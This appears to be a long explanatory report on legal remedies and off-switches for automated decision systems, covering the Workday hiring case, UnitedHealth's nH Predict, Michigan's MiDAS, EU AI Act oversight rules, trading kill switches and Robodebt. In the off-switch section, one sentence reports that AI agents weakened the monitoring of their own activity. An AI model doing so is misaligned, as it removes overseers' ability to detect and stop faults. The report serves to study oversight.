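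Under the main federal law on job discrimination, rejected applicants must normally file a charge with the EEOC before they can sue. The deadline is 180 days, or 300 in states with their own agency, so someone who learns about the automated tool a year after her rejection may already be too late.

States can keep another route open by writing disparate impact into their own discrimination laws, as New York did in December 2025. An applicant there can win without showing that the employer meant to discriminate, unless the employer proves that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. National Law Review notes that a bias audit could serve as evidence in such a case, which gives employers another reason not to publish one.

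### Michigan's false fraud findings

Compensation can take years even when the organisation admits it was wrong. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't reply within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

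The agency later reviewed its findings up to August 2015. Of 40,195 accusations that the system had made alone, 85% were wrong. The error rate was lower but still high, at 44%, for another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

The agency had refunded about $21 million by 2017. Damages were harder to get. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state argued that they had missed a six-month deadline, which it counted from the agency's notices rather than from the seizure of their money. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected that count in 2019. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the same court held that people could seek damages from the state if it violated their constitutional right to due process.

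Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. That is about $450 for each of the roughly 44,000 wrong findings before legal fees, though the actual payments were larger because only people whose money the agency had taken could claim. The payments came years too late for people the accusations had driven into bankruptcy.

### Does a software supplier answer for its customers' hiring?

Michigan's claimants knew whom to sue, but Mobley had more than 100 possible defendants, each of which had rejected him once. He instead sued the developer that supplied them all, and his case has become the main American test of whether a developer is liable for decisions its customers make.

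Workday says that it only provides software and that employers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but might be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly handed part of their hiring to its tools. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, and the remaining claims rest on disparate impact.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claims against Workday proceed together for the time being, so that other applicants over 40 could hear about the case and join. Workday objected that its tools affect applicants differently from one employer to the next. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the judge saw a common injury, the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms. More than 15,000 people have joined. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights,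 Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period. Those who joined are therefore probably a tiny fraction of those who could have.

In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under Californian law from people who live and applied outside the state. The applicants say Workday designed, trained and ran the tools in California, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The judge also let applicants pursue a claim that the software screens people out using proxies such as gaps in employment, which can count against those who have been ill, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

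The present fight is over whether applicants can sue as a group on the claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. They asked for this in September, arguing that Workday's tools apply the same screening logic for every customer, so that a court could settle whether the tools discriminate once for everybody. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its main arguments:

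- Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- There is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000 people at all.
- The data handed over in the case don't include applicants' ages, and the applicants' own expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants describe the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

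The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people join a case like this only after being rejected or hearing nothing. Suppose one employer's tool advances 40% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones, while an employer with no tool advances 30% of both. Unsuccessful older applicants at both employers would report the same experience, even though only the first employer treats older applicants worse than younger ones. A proper test would compare success rates by age.

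But the missing age data are a serious problem for the applicants, who have to prove their case. An employer or developer that never records age also leaves less evidence of age discrimination. Workday says its technology considers only job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products for bias.

The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still bring their own cases, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few probably would, given that the applicants themselves argue that expense and complexity make individual lawsuits unrealistic, according to Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026). Workday has also argued that federal age law gives job applicants no claim for disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view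 in other cases, according to HR Dive. After almost four years, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent.

Suing the employer instead can also be difficult. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent cases in which employers defeated discrimination claims without the court deciding whether the employers had used AI.

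### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 over nH Predict, the algorithm that had predicted Walter's discharge date. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The families' complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. News stories often report the 90% as the algorithm's error rate, but those 20 appeals provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of the other 9,980 denials.

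Patients must normally finish Medicare's own appeals process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealthcare had. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that Judge John Tunheim excused them in February 2025 because they had suffered irreparable harm and further appeals would have been futile. Humana, which faces a lawsuit over the same algorithm, argued in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that the process could not be futile because the patients suing Humana had won appeals. If courts accept this argument, some patients' successful appeals will become a reason to require others to appeal before suing.

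The judge found that federal Medicare law blocked several of the families' claims. Two survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made decisions on claims. The central question is therefore whether the company kept that promise, not whether the algorithm was accurate or fair. An insurer might avoid a similar claim by mentioning software in its plan documents.

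This also limits what the families can find out. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, and how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. But the company can withhold the algorithm's source code, rules and data, which the court considered irrelevant to whether the company broke its promise. The case could therefore establish who made the decisions without showing how often they were wrong.

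The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one measure of the damages they seek is how much members overpaid for their insurance. A court could calculate this for a large group much more easily than the value of the care each patient lost, but it may bear little relation to what any one family went through.

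Cigna's members are further along with their case over its automated denials. In October they asked a California court to approve a class of three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### Small penalties and missing rights to sue

Mobley and the Lokken family had to rely on discrimination and contract law because the newer laws on automated decisions give individuals few ways to sue. Colorado's law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and California's SB 947 leaves it mostly to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

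Under SB 947, a worker can sue on the state's behalf for a civil penalty of $500 per violation, but can't claim lost wages or compensation for distress, according to National Law Review. If an employer lets software dismiss someone who earns $4,000 a month, and she takes three months to find another job, she loses $12,000, and a $500 penalty is about 4% of that. Courts can also award punitive damages and order an employer to change its practices, so the cost to the employer could be higher. A bill in Congress would let workers claim their actual losses, or up to $20,000 per violation and $40,000 if it was wilful or repeated, but it is unlikely to pass.

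The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to make such cases easier to prove. It would have let courts order developers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that one of them had broken a relevant duty, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor.

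The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers some of the same issues. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. It also requires companies to disclose evidence. Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a court must presume a causal link when a system's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. This slightly overstates the rule, because the claimant must still show that the link is likely.

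However, the directive will not help most of the people discussed in this section. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss or for discrimination as such. It is also aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not organisations that only use the product. If faulty hospital software ranks a patient as non-urgent and her condition gets worse, she may have a claim against the developer. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool has no claim under the directive against the developer or the employer.

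She may still have a claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of the regulation. Someone rejected by software alone, without the safeguards in Article 22, could bring such a claim. But she would have to prove the breach, the damage and the link between them, without the help the abandoned directive would have given her.

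### Would wider liability deter useful systems?

Businesses argue that more liability would discourage them from using systems that improve decisions. Htin calls strict liability for rare and unforeseeable failures a tax on innovation, and prefers negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. He bases this on the Hand formula from American law, which treats a company as negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Under this formula, if better review would prevent 100 wrongful refusals a year that cost people $3,000 each, a deployer should be willing to spend up to $300,000 a year on it.

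Group claims can involve very large sums. If one in a thousand of the 1.1 billion rejected applications led to a $500 payment, the total would be $550 million. A company facing that risk might withdraw good tools as well as bad ones.

Liability can also push employers towards worse decisions if it applies only to software. Suppose managers wrongly reject 15 of every 100 good applicants and a tool wrongly rejects ten. An employer that has to compensate only the applicants wrongly rejected by the tool will save money by going back to its managers, who will wrongly reject five more in every 100. This is a good argument for applying the same rule to wrongful decisions whether people or software made them, as discrimination law broadly does, but a weaker argument against liability in general.

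Deployers also don't pay for most of their mistakes. The average Medicare payment for a nursing-home stay was $16,000 in 2023, and patients got 17% of nursing-home denials reversed. If wrongful denials are reversed at the same rate, an insurer that wrongly refuses a stay at that price saves about $13,300 on average. When a denial is reversed, the insurer pays only what it already owed. A regulator would have to charge a penalty of about $78,000 per reversal, nearly five times the price of the stay, to cancel the insurer's gain.

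A penalty that size would be excessive for an honest mistake, and it would lead insurers to approve care that patients don't need. Appeals also take up insurers' staff time and may lower their quality ratings. But the deployers' argument is least convincing when the deployer profits from its own errors. An insurer that denies care a patient needed keeps the money unless she appeals, whereas a bank that turns down a reliable borrower loses the interest she would have paid, so it already has some reason to fix a bad credit model.

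## Can a deployer switch a decision system off?

Appeals and lawsuits deal with decisions that a system has already made, and the system usually keeps making new ones in the meantime. An off-switch is supposed to stop it. Turning off the software is often easier than noticing in time that something is wrong and finding another way to make decisions about the people who are still waiting.

### What the AI Act asks for

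Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require a stop function from December 2027, but that function may not have to be part of the software. Under the European Commission's text, the developer can either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A hiring tool without a stop button might therefore comply if its instructions told the employer how to take it out of use.

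The Act doesn't specify how quickly the system must stop, how often anyone must test the stop function, or what should happen to unfinished cases. Technical standards could settle some of these details, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reported that standards bodies were still working on them. EU lawmakers later cited the delay in standards as a reason for postponing the rules.

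Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a risky system even without proof that anyone has suffered harm. But a deployer that isn't looking for problems will rarely have a reason to suspend anything, so the Act also requires deployers to monitor their systems. The European Commission's text makes an exception for banks and other financial institutions, which meet this duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law. A bank's chance of noticing that it is rejecting reliable borrowers will therefore depend on what those rules require it to monitor.

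### Why a safe state is hard to define

Article 14 requires a system to halt in a "safe state", which is much less obvious for a benefits system than for a robot. When the benefits system stops, a claimant who expected money on Friday doesn't get it. The agency has to decide what happens to her, and every option has drawbacks.

| What the agency does with new claims | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
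| Holds them until the system returns | Everyone entitled to money, who must manage without it |
| Pays everyone provisionally | The agency, and claimants who later have to repay |
| Has staff decide every claim | People at the back of the queue |
| Lets the software approve claims but has staff decide the rest | The agency, if the software is approving claims it shouldn't |

The best choice depends on the fault. If the software is wrongly refusing people, the agency can stop only the refusals and let it keep approving claims. That would be the wrong response if the software is overpaying people, especially if the agency later demands the money back, as the Dutch tax authority did from parents.

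A bank that stops its credit-scoring system has similar choices, except that it can hardly lend to everyone provisionally. Unlike benefit claimants, who have nowhere else to apply, its applicants can try another lender, although someone about to lose the house she wants to buy may not have time.

### The parts of an off-switch

An off-switch that protects people needs more than a way to stop the software. It has seven parts:

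1. a signal that somebody monitors, such as the daily number of refusals
2. a threshold at which they must act
3. a named person with the authority to stop the system
4. a technical means of stopping it
5. a fallback process for new cases
6. a list of past decisions to reopen
7. conditions for restarting

Which faults a deployer can find depends largely on which signal it monitors. Suppose a benefits system makes 2,000 decisions a day and normally refuses 20% of claims, or 400. Through chance alone, daily refusals would exceed 454 about once in two years, so the agency might set its threshold at 454. A fault that raised the refusal rate to 25% would produce about 500 refusals a day, and the agency would almost certainly notice on the first day.

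Now suppose the fault instead makes the system refuse everyone on parental leave, and 40 such people claim each day. The system would normally refuse eight of them, so refusing all 40 raises total refusals only to about 432. The total would pass the threshold on roughly one day in ten. If the agency tracked claimants on parental leave separately, it would immediately see their refusal rate jump from 20% to 100%.

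Real refusal rates also vary with the season and the day of the week, so the agency would have to set a looser threshold and would miss more small faults. It also can't use the refusal rate to detect a system that refuses the usual number of people but refuses the wrong ones. Staff have to recheck a random sample of decisions to find that fault. If 5% of decisions were wrong, a daily sample of 50 would contain two or three wrong decisions on average, though the reviewers might not recognise them.

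The system itself can also cause the signal to fail. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had weakened the monitoring of their activity.

A lower threshold catches faults sooner but causes more false alarms, and each false alarm sends 2,000 people a day into the fallback process. One solution is to have two thresholds, a lower one that starts an investigation and a higher one that stops the system.

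The person who decides to stop the system should not need permission from a manager whose targets depend on keeping it running. She also needs a deputy who can make the decision when she is away. The off-switch has to stop any actions the system has already set in motion. If an employer turns off a hiring tool at noon but 300 rejections are queued on its email server for overnight delivery, applicants will still receive them unless the switch stops the queue.

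As the queue grows, the agency comes under more pressure to restart the system before anyone has fixed it. Agreeing on restart conditions beforehand, including which tests the system must pass and who will sign off the results, can make that pressure easier to resist.

### Sixty thousand decisions to recheck

Suppose the agency finds the fault after 30 days. By then the system has made 60,000 decisions, any of which might be wrong, and 2,000 new claims arrive every day. If a reviewer can decide 20 cases a day, at about 24 minutes each, the agency needs 100 reviewers just to keep up with new claims.

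Let *B* be the number of old decisions to recheck, *n* the number of new cases a day and *c* the number of cases that reviewers can decide in a day. If *c* is greater than *n*, the agency will clear the backlog in *B* ÷ (*c* − *n*) days. Otherwise, it will never clear the backlog while the system is off.

| Reviewers | Cases they can decide in a day | What happens to the backlog of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
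| 30 | 600 | Grows by 1,400 a day |
| 100 | 2,000 | Never shrinks |
| 120 | 2,400 | Clears in 150 days |
| 150 | 3,000 | Clears in 60 days |
| 200 | 4,000 | Clears in 30 days |

Each extra day that the fault goes unnoticed adds five days to the recheck, because the agency's 120 reviewers have spare capacity for only 400 old decisions a day. If the agency had found the fault after three days, it would have had 6,000 old decisions to recheck, which would have taken 15 days.

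The agency can do much better if staff review only the cases that the fault could have affected. If the fault causes only wrong refusals, the software can go on approving 1,600 claims a day while staff decide the other 400. Even 30 reviewers could do that and still recheck 200 old cases a day. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 old decisions were refusals, so rechecking them would take 60 days. If the agency knew that the fault affected only people on parental leave, it would have 1,200 old cases to recheck, which would take six days.

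The agency could also repair the software and rerun it on all 60,000 cases. If 5% of the results changed, reviewers would have 3,000 cases to check. With the software deciding new claims again, 30 reviewers could finish in five days. This works only if the repair is sound and the agency has kept the data and the original results. It would also miss any error that the old and new versions share.

The agency should build its list of decisions to reopen from its own records rather than from complaints. Few people appeal, as the Medicare Advantage figures show, so a list based on complaints would leave out most of the people harmed by a fault.

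### Stop controls in share trading

There is little evidence on how well stop controls work in hiring and benefits systems. Trading firms have more experience, because regulators have required them to control their automated systems for over a decade. Their software trades shares rather than making decisions about people, but in both cases a fault can affect thousands of decisions before anyone checks them.

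Since 2011, American brokers have had to keep controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit and capital limits. The EU explicitly requires an off-switch. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any group of them, though the firm doesn't need a single button connected to every system.

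The regulation is much more detailed than the AI Act, and the European Commission's adopted text (2016) has something close to each part of an off-switch.

| Part | What EU trading rules require |
|---|---|
| Signal | Real-time alerts within five seconds of the event |
| Threshold | A preset number of repeated trades, after which the system disables itself |
| Person with authority | Monitoring staff whom regulators and exchanges can reach at all times |
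| Technical means | Immediate cancellation of unexecuted orders |
| Fallback process | Other ways to manage open orders and positions, which the firm tests every year |
| Past decisions | The ability to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order |
| Restart | A designated employee must re-enable a system that has disabled itself |

The rules also require firms to be able to shut a system down without creating disorder in the market, which is the trading equivalent of a safe state.

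On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because it couldn't stop its software for 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function no longer tracked how many shares it had traded. When 212 small customer orders reached this server, it sent millions of orders to the market and made over 4 million trades.

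Almost every part of an off-switch was missing or broken at Knight. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior employees saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the screen didn't show the limit, and the limit wasn't connected to the software sending orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the software and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market.

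The technology team tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before and concluded that they satisfied the SEC's rule. The reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They hadn't asked what would happen if this software malfunctioned. A deployer could easily make the same mistake with the AI Act by confirming that a stop button exists without asking who would press it and when.

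Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

Ten years later, Citigroup made some of the same mistakes, even though Britain had kept the EU's stop rules, which had been in force for years. In May 2022 a trader at the bank's London trading company meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's financial conduct regulator, the FCA (2024), the company's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm.

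The company used hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and soft blocks, which warn the trader but let her continue. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the company's financial soundness, found in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the order set off 711 alerts in a single pop-up window. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without reading the rest. The company's New York desk had a hard block on total order size that would have stopped the entire order, but the London desk didn't have one.

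The monitoring teams didn't help. One team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it didn't react to 284 alerts. The trader noticed the mistake unprompted and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The two regulators fined the company about £62 million in total.

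The algorithm was designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the order.

More recent reviews suggest that most firms now have basic controls but that some manage them poorly. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found that all of them had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But in some firms it was unclear who was responsible for those controls, and firms that bought their algorithms relied on the supplier's testing. The FCA required two firms to give formal assurances that they would improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that, in an EU-wide check, most firms had integrated such controls but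 their practices were "not always robust".

Knight and Citigroup show how stop controls can fail, but none of the evidence here shows how often they fail or work. A firm that halts a faulty algorithm after two seconds has no reason to publicise it, and regulators have little reason to bring a case.

### Which lessons carry over

The clearest lesson is that a deployer should stop a malfunctioning system before looking for the cause. Knight's staff kept the software running while they investigated, although they could already see that something was badly wrong. If Knight had connected its capital limits to its order software, the software would have stopped without anyone having to understand the fault. A benefits agency could similarly program its system to stop issuing refusals when the refusal rate for any group passes a limit.

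Another precaution, based on the example of Citigroup's slow algorithm, is to delay sending refusals. An agency that holds each refusal for two days can withdraw about 800 of them, unsent, if it finds a fault. Everyone the system refuses would wait two more days for an answer. That delay matters to someone who needs to appeal quickly, but it is short compared with the months that people now spend reversing a wrong decision.

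Warnings also have to be few enough for someone to read. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order, and that repeated warnings also alert monitoring staff. The same approach would suit a caseworker who sees a warning on every tenth file and has learned to click past it.

However, trading differs from decisions about people in ways that make an off-switch easier to use:

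- **Losses.** Knight's error cost Knight an average of $10 million a minute, so the company badly wanted to stop. An insurer that wrongly refuses care saves money for as long as the fault continues.
- **Speed of detection.** A trading firm can see its position within seconds, whereas an employer may never learn that it rejected a good applicant.
- **The effect of stopping.** When a trading firm cancels its open orders, other firms are still there to trade. When an agency stops deciding claims, claimants go without money.

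An agency that can stop its software in five seconds gains little from that speed if it takes 30 days to find the fault. It would help claimants more by spending its money on better monitoring.

### When the supplier controls the system

A deployer that rents its software may not be able to stop it, or to keep it running. *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (TechTarget, 2026), an interview with the lawyer Monique Bhargava, reports that large companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on AI features in software they already use. Some now ask for contracts that give them the right to stop such features, because the software runs on the supplier's computers and they can't switch it off themselves.

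A system that is embedded in another is especially hard to stop. Suppose an employer's recruitment software contains a scoring tool from a second company. The employer turns off the display of scores, but the software still sorts applicants by score, so managers still read the highest-scoring applications first. Or suppose a city stops using a fraud score that it has already shared with three other agencies. Unless the city tells them it has stopped, the agencies will keep using the old scores. To stop such a system, the deployer needs a list of every place where the system's outputs end up.

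ESMA expects trading firms to have an unconditional ability to suspend an algorithm they rent, without the supplier's consent or help. The firms also remain fully responsible for what the algorithm does. An employer whose contract gave it the same ability could stop a hiring tool even outside the supplier's working hours.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, probably wouldn't give ordinary deployers the power to switch a decision system off. It would require developers of certain very powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to do so. It would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, and Bhargava doubts that it would reach businesses that just use such systems.

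A supplier can also shut down a system that the deployer wants to keep running. In 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't separate those users from others, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mondaq. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend the service if providing it becomes unlawful or much more expensive, and exclude liability for the customer's losses. Storing the model in the customer's own country doesn't prevent a shutdown if the supplier can still access it remotely.

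A deployer needs a fallback process for this case too. Mondaq's suggestions include a second supplier, older software and manual procedures. A second supplier is the quickest replacement if the first disappears. But it may be a poor fallback when the deployer has stopped the system because of a fault, since two models trained on the same past decisions may well share the same bias.

### Why organisations hesitate to stop

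Manual procedures need people, and organisations often buy decision software to employ fewer of them. If the benefits agency had 100 caseworkers and kept 30 after it introduced the system, turning the system off adds 1,400 people a day to the queue, or 28,000 after 20 days. If the fault makes 5% of decisions wrong, leaving the system on harms 100 people a day, most of whom don't know that a fault was the cause. The official in charge will get angry calls about the queue and very few about the errors.

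The remaining staff may also have lost the skills they need. Gaube and colleagues describe handover, in which people take over when a system fails, as the least demanding form of effective oversight, but even handover requires people who understand the situation well enough to take control safely. A caseworker who has approved the software's recommendations for three years may struggle to decide a complicated claim from the beginning. She could stay in practice by deciding some claims every week without seeing the software's answer, and the agency could use those decisions as a sample for checking the system.

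Some hesitation about stopping a system is reasonable. Suppose the fault has raised the system's error rate from 5% to 10%, but overworked caseworkers would get 12% wrong. Stopping the system would then increase the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 240 a day and make everyone wait longer. It might still be right to stop if the system's errors all fell on one group, such as parents on leave, and the caseworkers' were spread more evenly.

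Instead of replacing the software entirely, the agency could have staff decide just the claims it would refuse. In this example, that takes only 20 reviewers for 400 claims a day, and with 30 the agency could also start on the old cases. If it cuts its staff below 20, it would have to leave some claimants waiting or let a system it knows to be faulty go on refusing them.

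## When do courts and governments shut systems down?

Officials who run a faulty system often have reasons to keep it going, so someone outside the agency may have to stop it. The broadest study of how this happens is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab, a British research group. It found 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled.

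### Why public bodies cancel systems

The researchers asked experts in these countries for examples and searched news stories and official documents, mostly in 2020. They then recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each cancellation.

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency or government doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
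| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a public body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

These add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system. Almost every case with a critical official review, for example, also had critical media coverage. Nine of the 19 "legal action" cases were city councils banning facial recognition or predictive policing, and the other ten were lawsuits and formal complaints.

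Of the 61 cancellations, 18 were pre-emptive bans. Public bodies stopped 31 of the other 43 systems only when they were already in use, and official reviews or legal challenges led to 18 of those 31 cancellations. The German state of Baden-Württemberg did better with PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, by commissioning an outside review during the trial. It used the findings when deciding not to continue.

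The researchers relied partly on the press to find cancellations. An agency that quietly dropped a tool probably isn't in the sample, so the study is likely to overstate how often media coverage plays a part. The study also has no comparison group of systems that faced the same criticism and survived, which makes it better evidence of how cancellations happen than of how likely they are. Twenty-four cancellations would be an impressive record if journalists had criticized 30 systems, but a poor one if they had criticized 1,000.

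### Robodebt

From 2016, Australia's benefits agency used an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to find people it thought it had overpaid. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their income each fortnight. But their benefits depended on their actual income in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would spread her yearly income of $26,000 evenly and assume she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips that were years old, the agency would bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

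- **December 2014.** Government lawyers advised that the law did not allow the agency to base debts on averaged income.
- **July 2016.** The agency launched the automated scheme, which was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week.
- **March 2017.** A tribunal member ruled that a debt based on averaging had no legal basis. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme.
- **February 2019.** Madeleine Masterton brought a test case in the Federal Court. The agency then recalculated her debt as zero.
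- **November 2019.** The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. Eight days later, in a second test case, it agreed to a court order declaring such a debt unlawful.

The government halted the scheme 59 months after the lawyers' warning, 40 months after the launch and 32 months after the tribunal's ruling. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. Redden and colleagues point out that the scheme continued despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges that had made its effects clear.

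The tribunal's ruling and Masterton's case show how a scheme can continue after individual challenges succeed. Tribunal decisions did not bind the agency in other cases, and the government avoided a binding court judgment by not appealing. When Masterton sued, the government cancelled her debt, which removed most of what the court had to decide. Giving up one debt costs much less than defending the method behind hundreds of thousands, and most people never challenged theirs.

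The government refunded about $750 million and cancelled the debts it had not yet collected. It agreed to pay another $112 million to settle a class action in 2020, and a further $475 million in 2025 after new evidence about what officials had known. Much of that evidence came from a royal commission, which called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations at least in principle, including one for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and began consulting on that framework in late 2024. People who had paid false debts in 2016 waited years for refunds, which could not undo the distress the commission described.

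### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

SyRI was a Dutch system for detecting benefit, tax and employment fraud. It combined personal data from several public bodies, such as records of work, housing, debts and benefits, and flagged addresses for investigation. Municipalities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

- **2014.** The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, criticised the plans for SyRI. The Council remarked that it was hard to think of any personal data the system couldn't use. The government adopted the rules in September anyway.
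- **March 2018.** A coalition of civil liberties groups sued the state. Two well-known writers and a trade union federation also joined the case.
- **February 2020.** The District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.
- **April 2020.** The government announced that it would not appeal.

The SyRI ruling came at least 65 months after the first warnings, and the lawsuit took 23 of those months. There is no count of people affected comparable to the one for Robodebt, partly because the state did not have to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data.

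The secrecy that hid SyRI from residents also helped to defeat it in court. The state refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could use it to avoid detection. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they couldn't check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. They held that the law contained too few safeguards to justify its intrusion on privacy. The coalition did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone.

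The SyRI case was much more powerful than one person's appeal because it challenged the legal basis of the whole system, so the state could not end it by removing one address from a list. But a ruling against one law doesn't prevent parliament from passing a similar one. Within months of the ruling, campaigners were calling a new data-sharing bill "Super SyRI", and parliament eventually passed it.

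### Why the exam grades took four days

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm to assign grades to the ranked pupils, based largely on their school's past results. A strong pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade was therefore unlikely to get one.

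Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, or roughly 280,000. Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government agreed to give them their teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

| | Robodebt | SyRI | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning considered here | Internal legal advice, December 2014 | Official advice, 2014 | Parliamentary committee, July 2020 |
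| Halt | November 2019 | February 2020 | August 2020 |
| Time between them | 59 months | At least 65 months | 37 days |
| People or decisions affected | About 433,000 people | Unknown | About 280,000 lowered grades |

The exam algorithm was easier to stop partly because everyone received their results on the same morning and could compare them with classmates'. Robodebt's letters arrived one at a time over three years, and many recipients assumed that they had made a mistake. Most of SyRI's subjects didn't know about it. The pupils also faced a deadline, because universities were already allocating places, and they had parents and teachers to complain on their behalf, while people on benefits had fewer powerful allies.

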